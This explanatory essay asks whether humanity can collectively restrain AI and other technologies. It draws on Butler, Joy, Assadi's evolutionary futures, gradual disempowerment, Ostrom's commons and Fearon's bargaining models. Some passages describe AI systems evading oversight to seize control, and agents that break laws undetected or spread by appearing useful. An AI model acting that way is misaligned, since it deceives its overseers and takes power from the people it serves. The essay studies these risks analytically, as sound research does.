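# Can Humanity Avoid Being Overtaken by Its Own Technology Through Collective Restraint?

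## The question and where it comes from

Technology can displace the people who make it. Armies, firms and states with better machines tend to beat those without them, so each has a reason to adopt them, even when all would prefer that nobody did. One proposed solution is collective restraint, in which rivals jointly hold back from something that would give each of them an advantage. In 1863, Samuel Butler asked whether people could do this with the machines of the steam age. Others have since asked the same about nuclear and biological weapons, and today most people who ask are thinking of artificial intelligence (AI).

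### Two ways of being overtaken

Being overtaken means that people lose control of the future, or their place in the economy and government, to technology they made. Writers on AI describe two ways this could happen.

On the first, AI systems outmanoeuvre the people who oversee them, take control, and pursue aims nobody meant them to have. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this loss of control. It could happen if systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to a law-firm blog's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In most stories of this kind, the takeover is sudden.

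The second route is gradual and requires neither a seizure of power nor an AI that seeks it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and around 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, so the economy depends on people as both buyers and workers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that let AI decide. Wages and household spending shrink as a share of the economy, so households have less influence over what firms produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. The firms that profit can also spend their gains on lobbying and persuasion, which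 weakens the political tools people might have used to stop the process. In the mild version of this outcome, people stay comfortable but their wishes count for less and less. In the severe version, AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

This argument rests on incentives, and there is no known case in which the process has run its course. History might seem to count against it, since labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, through electrification and the computer. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move on to harder ones, while AI may compete at the harder ones too. That seems right, but it makes the conclusion depend on how general AI becomes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios,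 points out that they also assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Collective restraint would interrupt that progress.

Preventing a takeover might only require restraint from the few companies able to build the most capable systems, which could leave some of them unbuilt. Gradual disempowerment would call for restraint from very many firms, ministries and households, because it results from how they all use AI. Each of their choices seems sensible at the time, and there is no clear warning of the combined effect.

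### What holding back would involve

Rivals might decide not to build a technology at all. Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us* calls on humanity to do this by "closing the Gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all human work, and to superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best people at nearly every mental task. Rivals might instead build more slowly so that safety work can keep up, which people in AI call pacing. Or they might build a technology but limit its use or not use it at all, as when a government owns a system able to sentence criminals but leaves sentencing to judges.

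These forms of restraint differ in how easily a party can abandon them. A rival that has never built a system may need months or years to break its word, whereas one that has built the system but left it idle can switch it on overnight. Slowing down is difficult in another way, because the parties have to agree on a speed.

A party that holds back alone mostly just falls behind. Economists and political scientists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does best by doing something that leaves them all worse off when everyone does it. For example, suppose two bakeries on one street each earn 600 a week when both close on Sundays. If one opens on Sunday, it takes 100 of trade from the other and pays 40 in extra wages, so it earns 660 and its neighbour earns 500. If both open, neither gains any trade and both pay the wages, so each earns 560. Opening therefore earns a baker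 660 instead of 600 if the neighbour closes, and 560 instead of 500 if the neighbour opens. Since opening is better in either case, both open, and each earns 40 less than if both had closed.

The town could forbid Sunday trading, or the bakers could agree to close and check on each other. Either way, someone has to notice breaches and punish them. This is easy for the bakers, who can see whether a rival's shop is open. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, sees the same structure in nuclear disarmament, where breaches are much harder to detect, and suggests that similar arguments apply to pandemics and climate change.

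### Instinct and pressure

The bakery example holds whether the bakers are greedy or would love a day off but have rent to pay. Writers on technology often fail to distinguish two things that can drive a race. Competitive instincts are dispositions in people, such as aggression, the wish for status, and pleasure in coming first. Competitive pressure is the penalty an actor suffers for not doing what its rivals do, whatever its own wishes.

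Students of war have long argued over a similar distinction. In *Man, the State and War* (1959), Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, sorted explanations of how states behave into three "images". According to the Lowy Institute's tribute to him, these are explanations based on human nature and individual leaders, on the domestic politics of states, and on the system in which states live, with no authority above them. Waltz did not accept human nature as the main cause of war, because it is so complex that one can find support in it for almost any hypothesis, and because people with the same nature also make peace.

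The remedy depends on whether instinct or competitive pressure is to blame. If it is instinct, the task is to change people, through their upbringing, norms that shame recklessness, and the choice of calmer leaders. Some philosophers have even proposed biomedical means. If it is pressure, changing people would achieve little, because even the gentlest would still have to keep up with their rivals. The payoffs would have to change, through rules that bind every rival or a defence good enough that falling behind does no harm.

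A thought experiment helps to separate the pressure to compete from the motives of the people competing. Suppose the heads of all the rival companies and states were replaced with people who had no desire to win but still wanted their side to survive. If the race continued, pressure would be enough to drive it. If the race continued even when nobody would lose anything by stopping, the cause would lie in the people. Both causes probably contribute to real races, and they may be hard to distinguish in practice because a competitive industry tends to promote competitive people.

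### Butler, Joy and Hawking

*Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that Samuel Butler, a young Englishman, got hold of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in New Zealand and published an anonymous dialogue about it in late 1862. On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius.

Butler argued that machines evolve much as living things do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. They had advanced from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, at a speed no animal or plant could match, and he concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected these successors to keep people well fed and well treated, as people keep horses and dogs, because machines would need someone to tend and repair them. He nevertheless proposed destroying every machine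 at once, and he took any objection that this was impossible as proof that servitude had already begun.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, since the same letter jokes about steam engines mating. In any case, the last step of his argument is hasty, because he does not distinguish between three reasons people may be unable to give up machines: they have become slaves to them, they would go hungry without them, or nobody will go first. Only the third is a collective action problem.

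Butler went further in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel that grew out of the letter. He imagines a country behind high mountains whose people once read a learned book proving that machines would supplant them. They destroyed all machinery that had been in use for less than 271 years, a figure they reached by haggling, and forbade further invention. The narrator gets into trouble under this ban for having a pocket watch. The learned book describes a gradual danger, in which "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Its author also grants that those who use machinery wherever it is profitable seem to thrive best, which is already close to the idea of competitive pressure.

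Erewhon banned machines after a civil war that reportedly halved its population. The opponents of machines fought that war with every known improvement in weapons and several new ones. At the end of the book, the narrator has returned home and seeks investors for a plan to take a gunboat up Erewhon's river and ship the inhabitants to sugar plantations. He is not worried about resistance because the Erewhonians have no gunpowder. Butler was mocking missionaries and colonial promoters, but he also described what can happen to a country that restrains its technology when other countries do not.

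The next statement came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because their products might copy themselves, so that one robot or microbe could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought that small groups would need only knowledge to make such a robot or microbe, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons had required.

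Joy found two versions of the gradual route in other people's books. In a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose crimes Joy called murderous, people drift into such dependence on machines' decisions that the machines are in effective control and nobody dares turn them off. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an economic version, in which competing robot industries drive the prices of matter, energy and space beyond what humans can afford. Moravec allowed that governments could tax the robots and support people lavishly, perhaps for a long while.

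Joy considered moving off the planet and building defensive shields, and rejected both. That left relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He attributed the race to both instinct and pressure: "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need to know".

Joy's precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up without waiting for other countries to do the same. This supports his argument less than he supposed. By his own account, the United States judged that it would be safer without these weapons, which are expensive to develop and easy for others to copy. A country that benefits from stopping, whatever its rivals do, faces no collective action problem, so the precedent is little evidence about technologies that give an advantage to whoever keeps developing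 them. Joy recognized that his three fields would be harder to police because they had large commercial markets. He expected that verifying compliance would be difficult but possible, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. Not all of his forecasts came true. He thought a breakthrough in molecular "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen.

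A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998 had first alarmed Joy. Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment.

The physicist Stephen Hawking told *The Times* in March 2017 that aggression had long helped people survive and that evolution had built it into their genes, but that with modern technology this instinct might now destroy everyone through nuclear or biological war. *Without a ‘world government’ technology will destroy us, says Stephen Hawking* (Sulleyman, 2017) reports his view that people had to control the instinct "by our logic and reason". He thought some form of world government might do this, though it "might become a tyranny". He was still optimistic. *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally ‘Destroy Us All’* (Abramson, 2017)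 reports that he also had in mind environmental dangers and the possibility that AI would supplant people.

The diagnosis and the cure fit together badly, though a few sentences to a newspaper shouldn't be read too closely. Reason can restrain someone who is about to lash out, but not the baker who has calculated that he should open on Sunday, or a calm government that builds a weapon because it expects its rival to build one. World government is mainly a remedy for the pressure between rivals, since it would change what each has to fear from the others even if nobody's instincts changed.

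### The question in 2026

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. As that share grows, a developer loses more by holding back while others don't.

There are roughly four views on whether people could hold back together. Some writers expect competition to determine the outcome whatever people want, and Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, one that almost nobody would have chosen. Others, including Joy, believe that rivals can agree to stop and can check on one another. Those who doubt this sometimes conclude that only an authority over all the rivals could hold them back, which raises Hawking's worry about tyranny. And some think restraint is the wrong aim, as Kurzweil did in 2000.

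## The view that competition will decide, whatever people want

On this view, groups that adopt a winning technology grow, while groups that refuse it shrink or end up copying the winners, so people's preferences make little difference in the long run. Assadi, of the Center for the Governance of AI, has set out the reasoning most carefully. He argues that nobody has good grounds to rule out this outcome, though he does not predict it.

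### How farming spread

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. To identify such a future, Assadi compares the result with what the dominant actors would have picked beforehand if they could have deliberately steered events. The difference has to be large and lasting. A bargain that leaves every party somewhat disappointed still counts as a choice, as does competition that people set up for a purpose, such as elections. The definition is neutral about value, so an evolutionary future could turn out to be good.

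Assadi's historical case is the spread of farming. Crops yield more food from a given area than hunting and gathering do, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers ate worse and had more disease than foragers, and most people would probably not have chosen the change. The writer Jared Diamond called it the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects that it was not really a mistake, because nobody decided that it should happen.

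He treats this account as only a plausible reading of the genetic evidence, and he points out that Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across a continent. Even if the account is correct, it shows what competition does when collective restraint is unavailable. It doesn't show how often restraint fails among people who can sign treaties and inspect one another.

### Selection among machines

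Assadi imagines a future in which digital minds, which run as software, become the world's main workers and decision-makers. An employer could copy its best worker a thousand times in an afternoon and then edit the copies. Versions that concentrate for longer, enjoy their work more or fear failure more would do better and multiply. Traits that take effort and bring no benefit would dwindle, as the feet of whales' ancestors did. The minds' goals could change in the process, and the world would then change too, because these minds would be making the decisions.

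This would make late restraint less valuable. Even if a later generation managed to stop competing and choose its future together, competition would already have shaped what that generation wanted. Assadi also describes how competition could decide the future without changing people's values. If technology one day stops improving, the practices that win at that level of technology may stay dominant indefinitely.

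The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar process in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until the economy is highly productive but contains no conscious beings. In another, minds still have experiences, but competition replaces play, humour and art with work. Bostrom argued that if the traits that favoured survival were not the ones that made life valuable, the only remedy might be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits were favoured.

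Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the reasoning to AI agents of the kind companies already sell, rather than to uploaded minds, which may never exist. He starts from three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents seem to meet all three conditions, because firms want different agents for different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers and rivals copy the versions that work best.

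Hendrycks expects less scrupulous AI agents to generally outperform more scrupulous ones, and the firms that use them to gain on their competitors. Suppose one firm instructs its agent never to break the law, and another instructs its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when doing so is useful and would go unnoticed. Hendrycks calls the resulting behaviour selfish, though the agents need not intend anything. It could also spread quickly, because software can go through many generations within one human generation.

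Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, though, and meeting them does not make a population selfish. Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's own examples, meet them too. People gave up Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, so selection gave them something better. Which traits spread depends on who does the selecting and what they can see. A firm that fears lawsuits has reason to reject an agent that breaks the law. To get from selection to selfishness, Hendrycks needs the further premise that people cannot reliably tell good agents from bad ones. He supports it by saying that an AI can spread by merely appearing useful. How far this holds depends on how well people can test and monitor the systems they buy. He also concedes that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent the competition that drives selection.

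### Three exits and a lower bound

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that benefit whoever adopts them but that few people want. But it might not use this power, or it might not last. Even if it ruled for a million years before breaking up into rival states, that would be only a small part of the time the earth has left to support life.

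Strong multilateral coordination could restrain competition without a common ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots, assigned the spots by lot, and each moved to the next spot every day. They monitored and enforced these rules themselves. States have sometimes coordinated in a comparable way, as when they limited the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

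A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because a group could ignore its competitors without losing its way of life. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, who could keep foraging because farmers had no ships able to reach them. He says the physics of outer space may one day protect groups in a similar way, but regards the eventual balance between attack and defence as unknown.

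If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no figures, but suppose for illustration that the three chances are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Their product is about 0.39, so someone with these beliefs should put the chance of an evolutionary future at about 39% or more. It could be higher because a world government or a strong agreement might exist and still fail to control competition. The formula also leaves out futures in which people die out or AI systems seize power first. Someone who gave those a 20% chance would multiply 0.39 by 0.8 and get about 0.31.

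Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires a set of very confident beliefs. They can be a little less confident than this suggests. If each exit has a 63% chance of existing when the earlier ones fail, the chance that all of them fail is only about 5%. But these chances are unlikely to be independent. Mistrust that prevents rivals from forming a world government would probably make a strong agreement harder too, so an agreement is usually more likely to fail if world government has already failed. The 5% is also a lower bound, so the probability could be higher.

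The assumption behind the bound is more doubtful than the figures. Even with all three exits closed, competition might lead somewhere that many people like. Assadi himself notes that most people today are richer, healthier and more literate than nearly everyone who came before them. Competition might also be too weak or too slow to override what people want. To allow for these possibilities, one could multiply the bound by the chance that unchecked competition does produce a lasting result that almost nobody would have chosen. If that chance is 0.6, again for illustration, the bound falls from 0.39 to about 0.24.

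### The argument from simultaneous invention

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, are far more certain. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. They expect AI that fully replaces human workers to arrive whatever anyone decides, and they welcome it.

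Much of their evidence comes from inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* lists many more cases, including the electric telegraph, which had five inventors. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after developing separately for over 10,000 years, both had irrigation, currency, monumental stone buildings and professional armies. They conclude that technologies appear soon after their prerequisites do, and that people discover this order rather than choose it.

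These cases show that no single inventor can prevent an invention by declining to make it. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But nobody was trying to prevent cheap aluminium, so we can learn little from the example about what happens when all the likely inventors agree to stop. The historical record is also skewed, because it contains few traces of inventions that people could have made but never did.

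The essay has better evidence in a few cases where authorities did resist a technology. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues are right that all three efforts failed. But Britain wanted to keep its machines and deny them to its rivals, who had a strong incentive to smuggle them out. This differs from collective restraint, in which rivals agree to go without the technology.

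Barnett and colleagues also concede that "delaying or regulating" a technology may be possible, even where giving it up is not. Pacing requires only delay. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's (2025) reply to the essay, rejects total determinism and defends differential technology development, which means trying to influence which technologies arrive first. One can accept that telescopes require lenses, or that AI will eventually do most work, and still think it matters whether tools for overseeing AI arrive before the systems that need overseeing.

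### Economy, culture and state

Gradual disempowerment is the version of this view that applies most directly to AI now, while farming and digital minds are remote from the present. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI erodes people's value to the economy as workers and buyers, and they apply the same reasoning to culture and the state.

People have always made, passed on and consumed culture. This put some limit on how harmful it could become, since a custom that ruined its followers would tend to lose them. AI systems can now write, compose, recommend and keep people company at very little cost. If they come to produce and select most of what people read and watch, ideas could spread because they hold attention or exploit weaknesses, even when they do people no good. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins with culture, because that is where people form the values they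 use to govern everything else. It also claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. That claim is too confident, because researchers still dispute how large those effects were, and the work the paper cites for them dates from 2014.

States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, which gives even the subjects of a dictatorship some influence. A government that got its revenue from AI companies' taxes and used AI for administration and policing would need much less cooperation from people. Kulveit and colleagues think it could become very effective and stop answering to its citizens. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on what the government did.

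Losses in each area make losses in the others harder to reverse. Voters could tax AI profits and share out the proceeds, but AI-written media can influence how they think about such a tax. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a related process in which dependence on AI creates more dependence. Once AI runs part of an economy faster than people can follow, everyone else needs more AI to keep up. People then lose the skills they would need to take back control, and vital infrastructure could collapse if AI were removed from it.

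### Would a ban on superintelligence be enough?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements in AI are enough for humans to lose control to it. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence would probably not prevent that, even if everyone obeyed it. An employer who wants to replace a bookkeeper needs only a system that keeps books about as well for less money, and the same is true of a ministry that wants to replace its clerks. Most of the steps in the argument could therefore happen under the ban.

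A ban might still halt disempowerment at a tolerable point if it kept enough essential tasks in human hands. Assadi notes that automation has not made labour worthless so far, partly because it raises the relative value of tasks that machines do not improve. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of the work of running a hospital, but the hospital could not open without people to do the rest. Those people could still bargain over their pay or refuse to work. However, AI could take over such essential tasks while still well short of superintelligence, so the ban would have to apply at a lower level of capability. The proposal in Keep the Future Human comes closer to this because it also covers artificial general intelligence.

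Even that would leave today's systems in use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that most people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. If such teams win on speed or price but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while people are still involved in all of it, and a rule against fully autonomous systems would not prevent this.

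So stopping gradual disempowerment altogether would probably require limits on ordinary AI, or on what follows from its use. Some of these limits would put a country at a much greater disadvantage against its rivals than others. A law that only people may serve as judges or ministers would do little to hold a country back, but requiring every company to keep human managers could hold it back a lot if AI managers turned out to be better. A country might therefore be able to protect people's political influence on its own, even if it needed an international agreement to protect their jobs.

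### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Some critics doubt that people would let this happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that worsens disempowerment but omit the feedback that would slow it. People who lose their livelihoods to machines tend to organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, struck partly to win rules on AI. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. The paper also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ so much.

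This is a good objection to the claim that adoption went smoothly, but a much weaker one to the claim that competition creates pressure to adopt. The paper acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Uneven adoption could even add to the pressure, since a region that holds back will see others moving ahead. To amount to collective restraint, resistance would have to affect all the main rivals or lead their governments to act together.

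Other critics think people will keep enough control to correct mistakes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still elect representatives and regulate AI, and could redistribute AI's earnings. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that disempowerment is roughly a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though this figure is only a guess. It also reasonably asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge.

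The answer depends on whether people could still reverse course by the time they wanted to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from the common practice of delegating decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. An investor, for example, can withdraw money from a fund. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. The right to vote would not be enough to restore it if governments could no longer carry out what voters asked for.

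*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while legislatures and people would keep working at roughly their present pace. If problems that would have taken thirty years to develop took only three, fixing them as they emerge would no longer be a reasonable plan. On present evidence, the pressure towards gradual disempowerment is real, but the argument does not establish that the result would be irreversible.

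### Nuclear power and slack

Many countries seem to persist with policies that put them at a disadvantage, which they would not do if competition decided everything. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. If they relaxed the restrictions, they could have more energy and avoid some of the illness and lost working hours that burning fossil fuels causes. No world government imposed these restrictions, and countries have kept them for decades without being overtaken by rivals that have more reactors.

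Assadi replies that competitive pressure may be unusually weak at present. Many societies are now far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can afford some expensive preferences. But if the wealth people can extract from fixed resources is limited, growth must eventually stop, and a rising population could then bring incomes back down to subsistence. Technology has also been changing too fast for any set of institutions to displace the others. If change slowed down, there would be time for selection to take place.

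Both replies are mainly about the distant future. The first depends on population growth, and people in many rich countries now have too few children to replace themselves. But digital minds that could copy themselves would bring the problem back very quickly. The second suggests that competition between institutions should be weak while technology is changing as fast as it is now. Neither gives much reason to think that restraint must fail in the next few decades.

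Barnett and colleagues argue that the world's restraint on nuclear power and human cloning is weak evidence that it could restrain AI. Countries lose little by restricting nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do nearly the same job, and human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage. They think the proper test is a technology with large, immediate benefits and no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. However, most countries have not built nuclear weapons, so this example does not show that restraint always fails.

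Still, the distinction seems right. Slack lets a society stick with a choice only if it can spare what it gives up. A rich country hardly notices what it loses by restricting reactors, but it might lose much of its future income and its military security by permanently giving up AI that could do most work. It would lose far less from a delay of a few months, so it might have enough slack for pacing even if it didn't have enough for a ban.

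## The view that rivals can agree to hold back

People often restrain one another without a ruler over them. Much of the evidence comes from the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation canals in *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990). She found communities that had looked after such resources themselves, some of them for centuries, without state management or private property. The biologist Garrett Hardin had supposed that users would ruin a shared resource unless the state managed it or divided it into private property.

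*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) compares grasslands in one region of inner Asia. About three-quarters of the pasture had degraded in the Russian part, where the state had put herders into permanent collective farms. Over a third had degraded in the Chinese part, which also had collectives and later split the land among households. Only a tenth had degraded in Mongolia, where herders had kept their custom of moving between seasonal pastures as a group. The three countries differ in other ways, so the custom may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that only state control or private property can save a shared resource.

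### How the fishers of Alanya policed themselves

Before the fishers of Alanya began rotating their fishing spots, they fought over the best ones, sometimes violently. The local cooperative took more than a decade of trial and error to settle its rules. The boats move east each day from September to January, then west to follow the migrating fish, so everyone gets an equal chance at the best spots.

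Ostrom points out that this rotation also makes cheating easy to catch. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will be there early in the morning, so an intruder will meet the person with the most reason to object. The fishers therefore monitor one another as they fish, with almost no extra effort. They dealt with the few breaches at the local coffeehouse. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, the agreement is not legally binding, and the fishers enforce it with social sanctions and occasional threats of violence. The compilers found no later reports on the fishery, so we don't know how long the system lasted.

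Alanya's fishers also had to sacrifice fairly little. In 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 spots, so a boat that drew no spot soon got its turn, and nobody had to give up a large advantage permanently.

Ostrom uses a simple game to explain why such agreements can work. Two herders share a meadow. If both limit their animals, each earns 10, and if both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Like the two bakers, each herder earns more by overgrazing, whatever the other does. Now suppose they can first agree on limits and hire someone to enforce them. If enforcement costs each herder 3, each ends up with 7 instead of nothing. The agreement is worth making as long as each herder's share of the cost is below 10. Neither risks anything by negotiating, because the contract takes effect only if both accept it.

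The game assumes a reliable enforcer, and Ostrom acknowledges that a real one might not be reliable. Herders can hire an arbitrator and go to court if necessary, but great powers have no stronger party to turn to, so they would have to enforce an agreement themselves, as the fishers did.

### Ostrom's principles applied to AI

Ostrom identified eight features of the institutions that had lasted. She called them design principles, but was not yet willing to say they were necessary. The table shows what each might mean for frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time and the few companies that build them).

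| Ostrom's principle | A possible equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A definition of which companies and systems the limits cover |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Limits that change as developers learn to get more from the same computing power |
| Users can help change the rules | Rival states and companies revise the limits together |
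| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Inspectors whom each side trusts, including some of its own |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | A small fine for a late report and severe sanctions for a secret project |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A standing panel that can rule on a suspected breach within days |
| Outside authorities respect users' right to organise | Governments allow companies to agree to slow down |
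| Several layers of organisation for large resources | Company rules within national laws, and national laws within an international agreement |

Some of these principles look achievable. Frontier AI has few developers, and they depend on specialised chips that only a handful of companies make, so boundaries would be easier to draw than for greenhouse gases. The principle about outside authorities would matter mainly to companies, since competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

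Other principles fit AI badly because they work only when the group can survive a breach. Small penalties work in a village because one offence does limited harm and the neighbours can watch what the offender does next. Ostrom describes an exception in the Japanese village of Shiwa. During a severe drought, a farmer who broke a dike to steal water could gain so much, and hurt others so badly, that the village needed everyone to comply. Even the guards were tempted, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the drought emergency ended. If secretly building a superintelligence gave a state a decisive lead, an agreement on AI would resemble Shiwa in the drought more than Alanya, and the emergency might last for decades. Monitoring would also be harder, because a rival cannot tell what a data centre is doing by looking at the building.

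Ostrom and colleagues themselves had doubts about applying local lessons to the whole world. Having more participants makes it harder to agree on rules and enforce them. Treaties are voluntary, so a government can hold out for special privileges before it joins. Technology changes so fast that past lessons go out of date. And if people ruin the planet, they cannot move to another one. Having many participants would be a far bigger problem for a deal to prevent gradual disempowerment than for a ban on superintelligence.

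Ostrom also drew her principles from institutions that had survived. She claimed only that her cases show self-government is feasible, not that it is likely.

### Why rational rivals miss good bargains

Two sides may fail to reach an agreement even when it would leave both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why this happens in war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. The stronger state can expect 50 from fighting (60 minus 10) and the weaker one 30 (40 minus 10). Any deal that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal.

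One obstacle to agreement is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to mislead the other to get better terms. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Russia made no real concessions, and Japan went to war. AI developers may have the same trouble. A company might exaggerate its progress to attract investors or hide it to protect a lead, so its rivals cannot easily tell what they would give up by stopping.

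The other reason is a commitment problem, which arises when a party would have an incentive to break the deal later and nobody could stop it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often deter cheating by threatening to retaliate next time, but that threat fails here because the victim would be dead. An AI agreement would have the same problem if the first state to cheat could permanently disable its rivals' projects.

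Fearon's model shows how large the advantage of striking first must be to rule out peace. In the territorial dispute, suppose the stronger state would win 75% of the time if it struck first, but only 45% of the time if it waited and was struck. If war did damage worth 10 to each side, the stronger state would want at least 65 (75 minus 10) to keep the peace, while the weaker state would concede at most 55 (45 plus 10), so no peaceful division would hold. If the damage to each side were 20, the stronger state would settle for 55 and the weaker would concede up to 65, so a deal would be possible. In general, peace can hold only if the gain from striking first is smaller than the combined damage war would do to the two sides.

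If we replace the war with an AI race, the dangers include everyone losing control of what they build. Two governments that both took this danger seriously would have more room for a deal, even if cheating offered a large advantage. A government that thought the danger was imaginary would have much less reason to keep its word.

The model is probably a little too bleak. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first had often caused wars by itself, and noted that the European powers of 1914 had earlier been at peace with the same weapons. He also thought that two states should be able to solve their problem by talking if they were in a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so.

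Commitment problems also arise when power shifts. A declining state may attack now because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, and the rising state cannot promise not to use its future strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to AI and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. That risk also gives the leader a reason to bargain. Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away.

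### Deposits, proofs and treaty bots

One way to make a promise binding is to back it with a deposit. Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012) proposed this in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* because countries could break their commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, without any real penalty. Each country would pay a deposit when it ratified a new agreement and add to it every year until the period covered by its target began. At the end of that period, it would get the money back if it had met its target and lose some or all of it if it hadn't. The deposit should be at least as large as the cost of complying, so that a country that could save 50 billion dollars by cheating would risk losing, for example, 60 billion.

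Assadi suggests that deposits could secure other agreements, such as peace treaties. For AI, the deposits might have to be impossibly large. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, so a country that expected to gain even 1% of that by cheating would expect an extra $1 trillion a year. A state with a decisive military lead might also take its deposit back by force. Deposits therefore seem better suited to an agreement to delay for a few months, where each side has less to gain by cheating.

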